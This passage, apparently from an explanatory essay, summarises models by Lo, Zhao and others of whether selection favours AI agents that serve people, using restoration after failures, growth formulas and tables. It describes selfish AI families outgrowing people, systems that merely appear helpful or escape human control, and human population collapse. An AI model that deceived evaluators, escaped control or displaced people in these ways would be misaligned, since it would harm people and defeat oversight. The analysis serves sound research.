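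For a boycott to work, selfish agents must also need partners. A company that grew both barley and hops could make beer alone, and no boycott would slow it down. Nor would a boycott slow selfish farms that traded only with one another. They would reinvest everything and outgrow a group of farms that sent half their beer to people. Chassang notes that this makes the problem harder than in human societies. Human groups that punish selfish members can prosper because their members cooperate with one another, but the farms' gifts go to people, who give nothing back.

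### When people restore the systems that helped them

AI agents that serve people might survive because people help them recover from breakdowns. Copies of an AI model share the same weights and often the same data centers, so one flaw or power failure can stop them all at once. Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that serving people can insure agents against such failures, if people restore the systems that have helped them before restoring others.

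Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider a family of copies of an agent in which only those whose behavior the environment happens to reward can reproduce. The family grows fastest if it divides its copies between behaviors according to how often the environment rewards each one. The reasoning is similar to that of the Kelly rule, with copies in place of dollars.

In Lo and Zhao's model, each copy either serves people or uses all its resources to make more copies. Suppose that serving people takes 10% of a copy's resources, and that a failure stops the whole family of copies in 2% of generations. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting from three months to a year. After a failure, people restore every copy that served them and no others.

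The table adds two assumptions to these figures. A copy that doesn't serve people leaves 1.5 copies in a normal generation, and each restored copy leaves one.

| Copies that serve people | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor after a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 5% | 1.49 | 0.05 | 39.4% |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.20 | 41.3% |
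| 50% | 1.43 | 0.50 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 34.2% |

Let *f* be the fraction of copies that serve people, *p* the chance of a failure and *c* the cost of service. If *m* is the number of copies a selfish copy leaves in a normal generation and *h* is the number a restored copy leaves after a failure, then

**average log growth = *p* × ln(*f* × *h*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(*m* × (1 − *c* × *f*))**

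This is largest when *f* equals *p*/*c*, which here is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. Some service therefore survives selection even though it slows the family down in 98% of generations.

This advantage may take a long time to show. In every normal generation, a family that serves nobody grows about 2% faster than one with the best mixture, and it has a 36% chance of getting through 50 generations without a failure. If it does, it will be nearly three times as large as a family that started at the same size with the best mixture.

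### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI must stay

Real people would make mistakes about which systems had helped them. Let *q* be the chance that they restore a copy that served them, and 1 − *q* the chance that they restore one that didn't. AI systems may also be able to recover without people. Let *a* be how much they can restore by themselves, as a fraction of what people can restore. Lo and Zhao's formula for the best share of service then becomes

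**best share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q* + *a*) ÷ (2*q* − 1)**

with a minimum of zero. In the example, if the systems can't restore themselves, the best share falls from 20% to about 15% when people are 95% accurate and to 8% when they are 90% accurate. Below about 85.5%, selection favors no service at all, because too many selfish copies get the insurance for free. If people are perfectly accurate but the systems can restore themselves a tenth as well as people can, the best share is about 10%. It reaches zero when they can do so about a fifth as well.

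Restoring the AI systems that helped people protects those systems from displacement only if it gives them something their rivals don't get. If an AI family's service made everyone healthier and people then restored all AI systems equally, its rivals would gain just as much without providing the service. People could also reward helpful systems in normal times. If the extra reward makes up for what the systems lose by serving, selection favors full service, but the systems are then being compensated for it.

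A family of AI systems can also protect itself against failures without people's help. In the example, devoting 10% of a copy's resources to serving people gets one copy restored after a failure. If putting the same resources into backups and spare computers restored more than one, the family would grow fastest by serving nobody. Lo and Zhao show that the switch is abrupt, so a small improvement in backup technology can end service entirely.

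Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect by itself. Suppose people can restore only a fixed amount of AI after each failure, and the AI systems can restore themselves 5% as well as people can. If the number of AI systems rises tenfold, each gets a tenth as much help from people. Self-restoration is then worth half as much as human help, which is far above the limit of a fifth, so selection no longer favors AI systems that serve people.

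Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, very heavy penalties can favor systems that merely appear helpful or that escape human control.

Even if selection favors some service to people, that may not be enough to keep them alive. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that serves people helps the human population grow, selfish AI makes it shrink, and both effects strengthen as the ratio of AI to people rises. If the two effects are equally strong per system and can increase without limit, people need more than half of all AI activity to serve them. In the example where AI could restore itself a tenth as well as people could, selection favored only about 10% of activity serving people. If AI can also outgrow the human population without human help, the number of people falls to zero.

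An AI population that can't restore itself at all is less dangerous. In a version of the model where people can restore less AI as their numbers fall, a shrinking human population leaves AI more exposed to failures. The AI population then shrinks too, which gives people a chance to recover.

If AI can restore itself, luck may decide the outcome. More people can restore more AI, which makes serving people more valuable and helps the human population grow further, but the same process can run in reverse. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened. Within ten human generations, AI service passed the level people needed in 52% of the simulations. Early failures helped people, because they slowed the growth of AI while the human population was still expanding.

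These figures are not forecasts, because Lo and Zhao assume how much AI helps or harms the human population instead of deriving it from wages and prices, and they say the key quantities are hard to estimate. The model also depends on copies in the same family behaving differently. If they all did the same thing, the family couldn't spread its risk by having only some of them serve people.

It is also uncertain whether people would restore AI systems out of gratitude. Today, the company that owns a failed model usually decides whether to bring it back, and the company has good reason to restore whichever models earn the most. The hospital's X-ray reader would benefit from its free work only if its owner, customers or a government counted that work in its favor.

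### What someone must see, and who pays

The three mechanisms need different information and put the cost on different parties.

| Mechanism | What someone must observe | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Giving later | Nothing, until the agent gives | People who need help now, then the agent once it starts giving |
| Trading only with agents that share | Other agents' principles, and for the conditional rule, how common sharing is | Agents that share, and everyone who loses from refused trades |
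| Restoring helpful systems | Which systems have served people | Systems that serve, and people who check and restore them |

An agent that postpones helping people needs no monitoring while it waits, but that also means nobody can tell whether it will ever help. An owner who promises that her agent will help people in 50 years is asking them to trust her, her heirs and every later version of the agent.

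A reliable record of what each agent has done for people would support both of the other mechanisms, because agents could use it to choose trading partners and people could use it to decide which systems to restore.

But someone would have to pay for that record, and those who pay may be at a disadvantage themselves. Lo and Zhao compare people who check AI systems carefully with people who help them indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from the AI service, the careful people do extra work for no extra benefit and gradually die out in the model, and the service disappears with them. Careful checking can last if those who do it get enough of the benefit and enough people already do it. Businesses could face a similar problem. Suppose a hospital paid to investigate how AI companies treat poor patients, then bought only from the best. This would improve care at other hospitals too,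 but its competitors would benefit without paying for the investigation.
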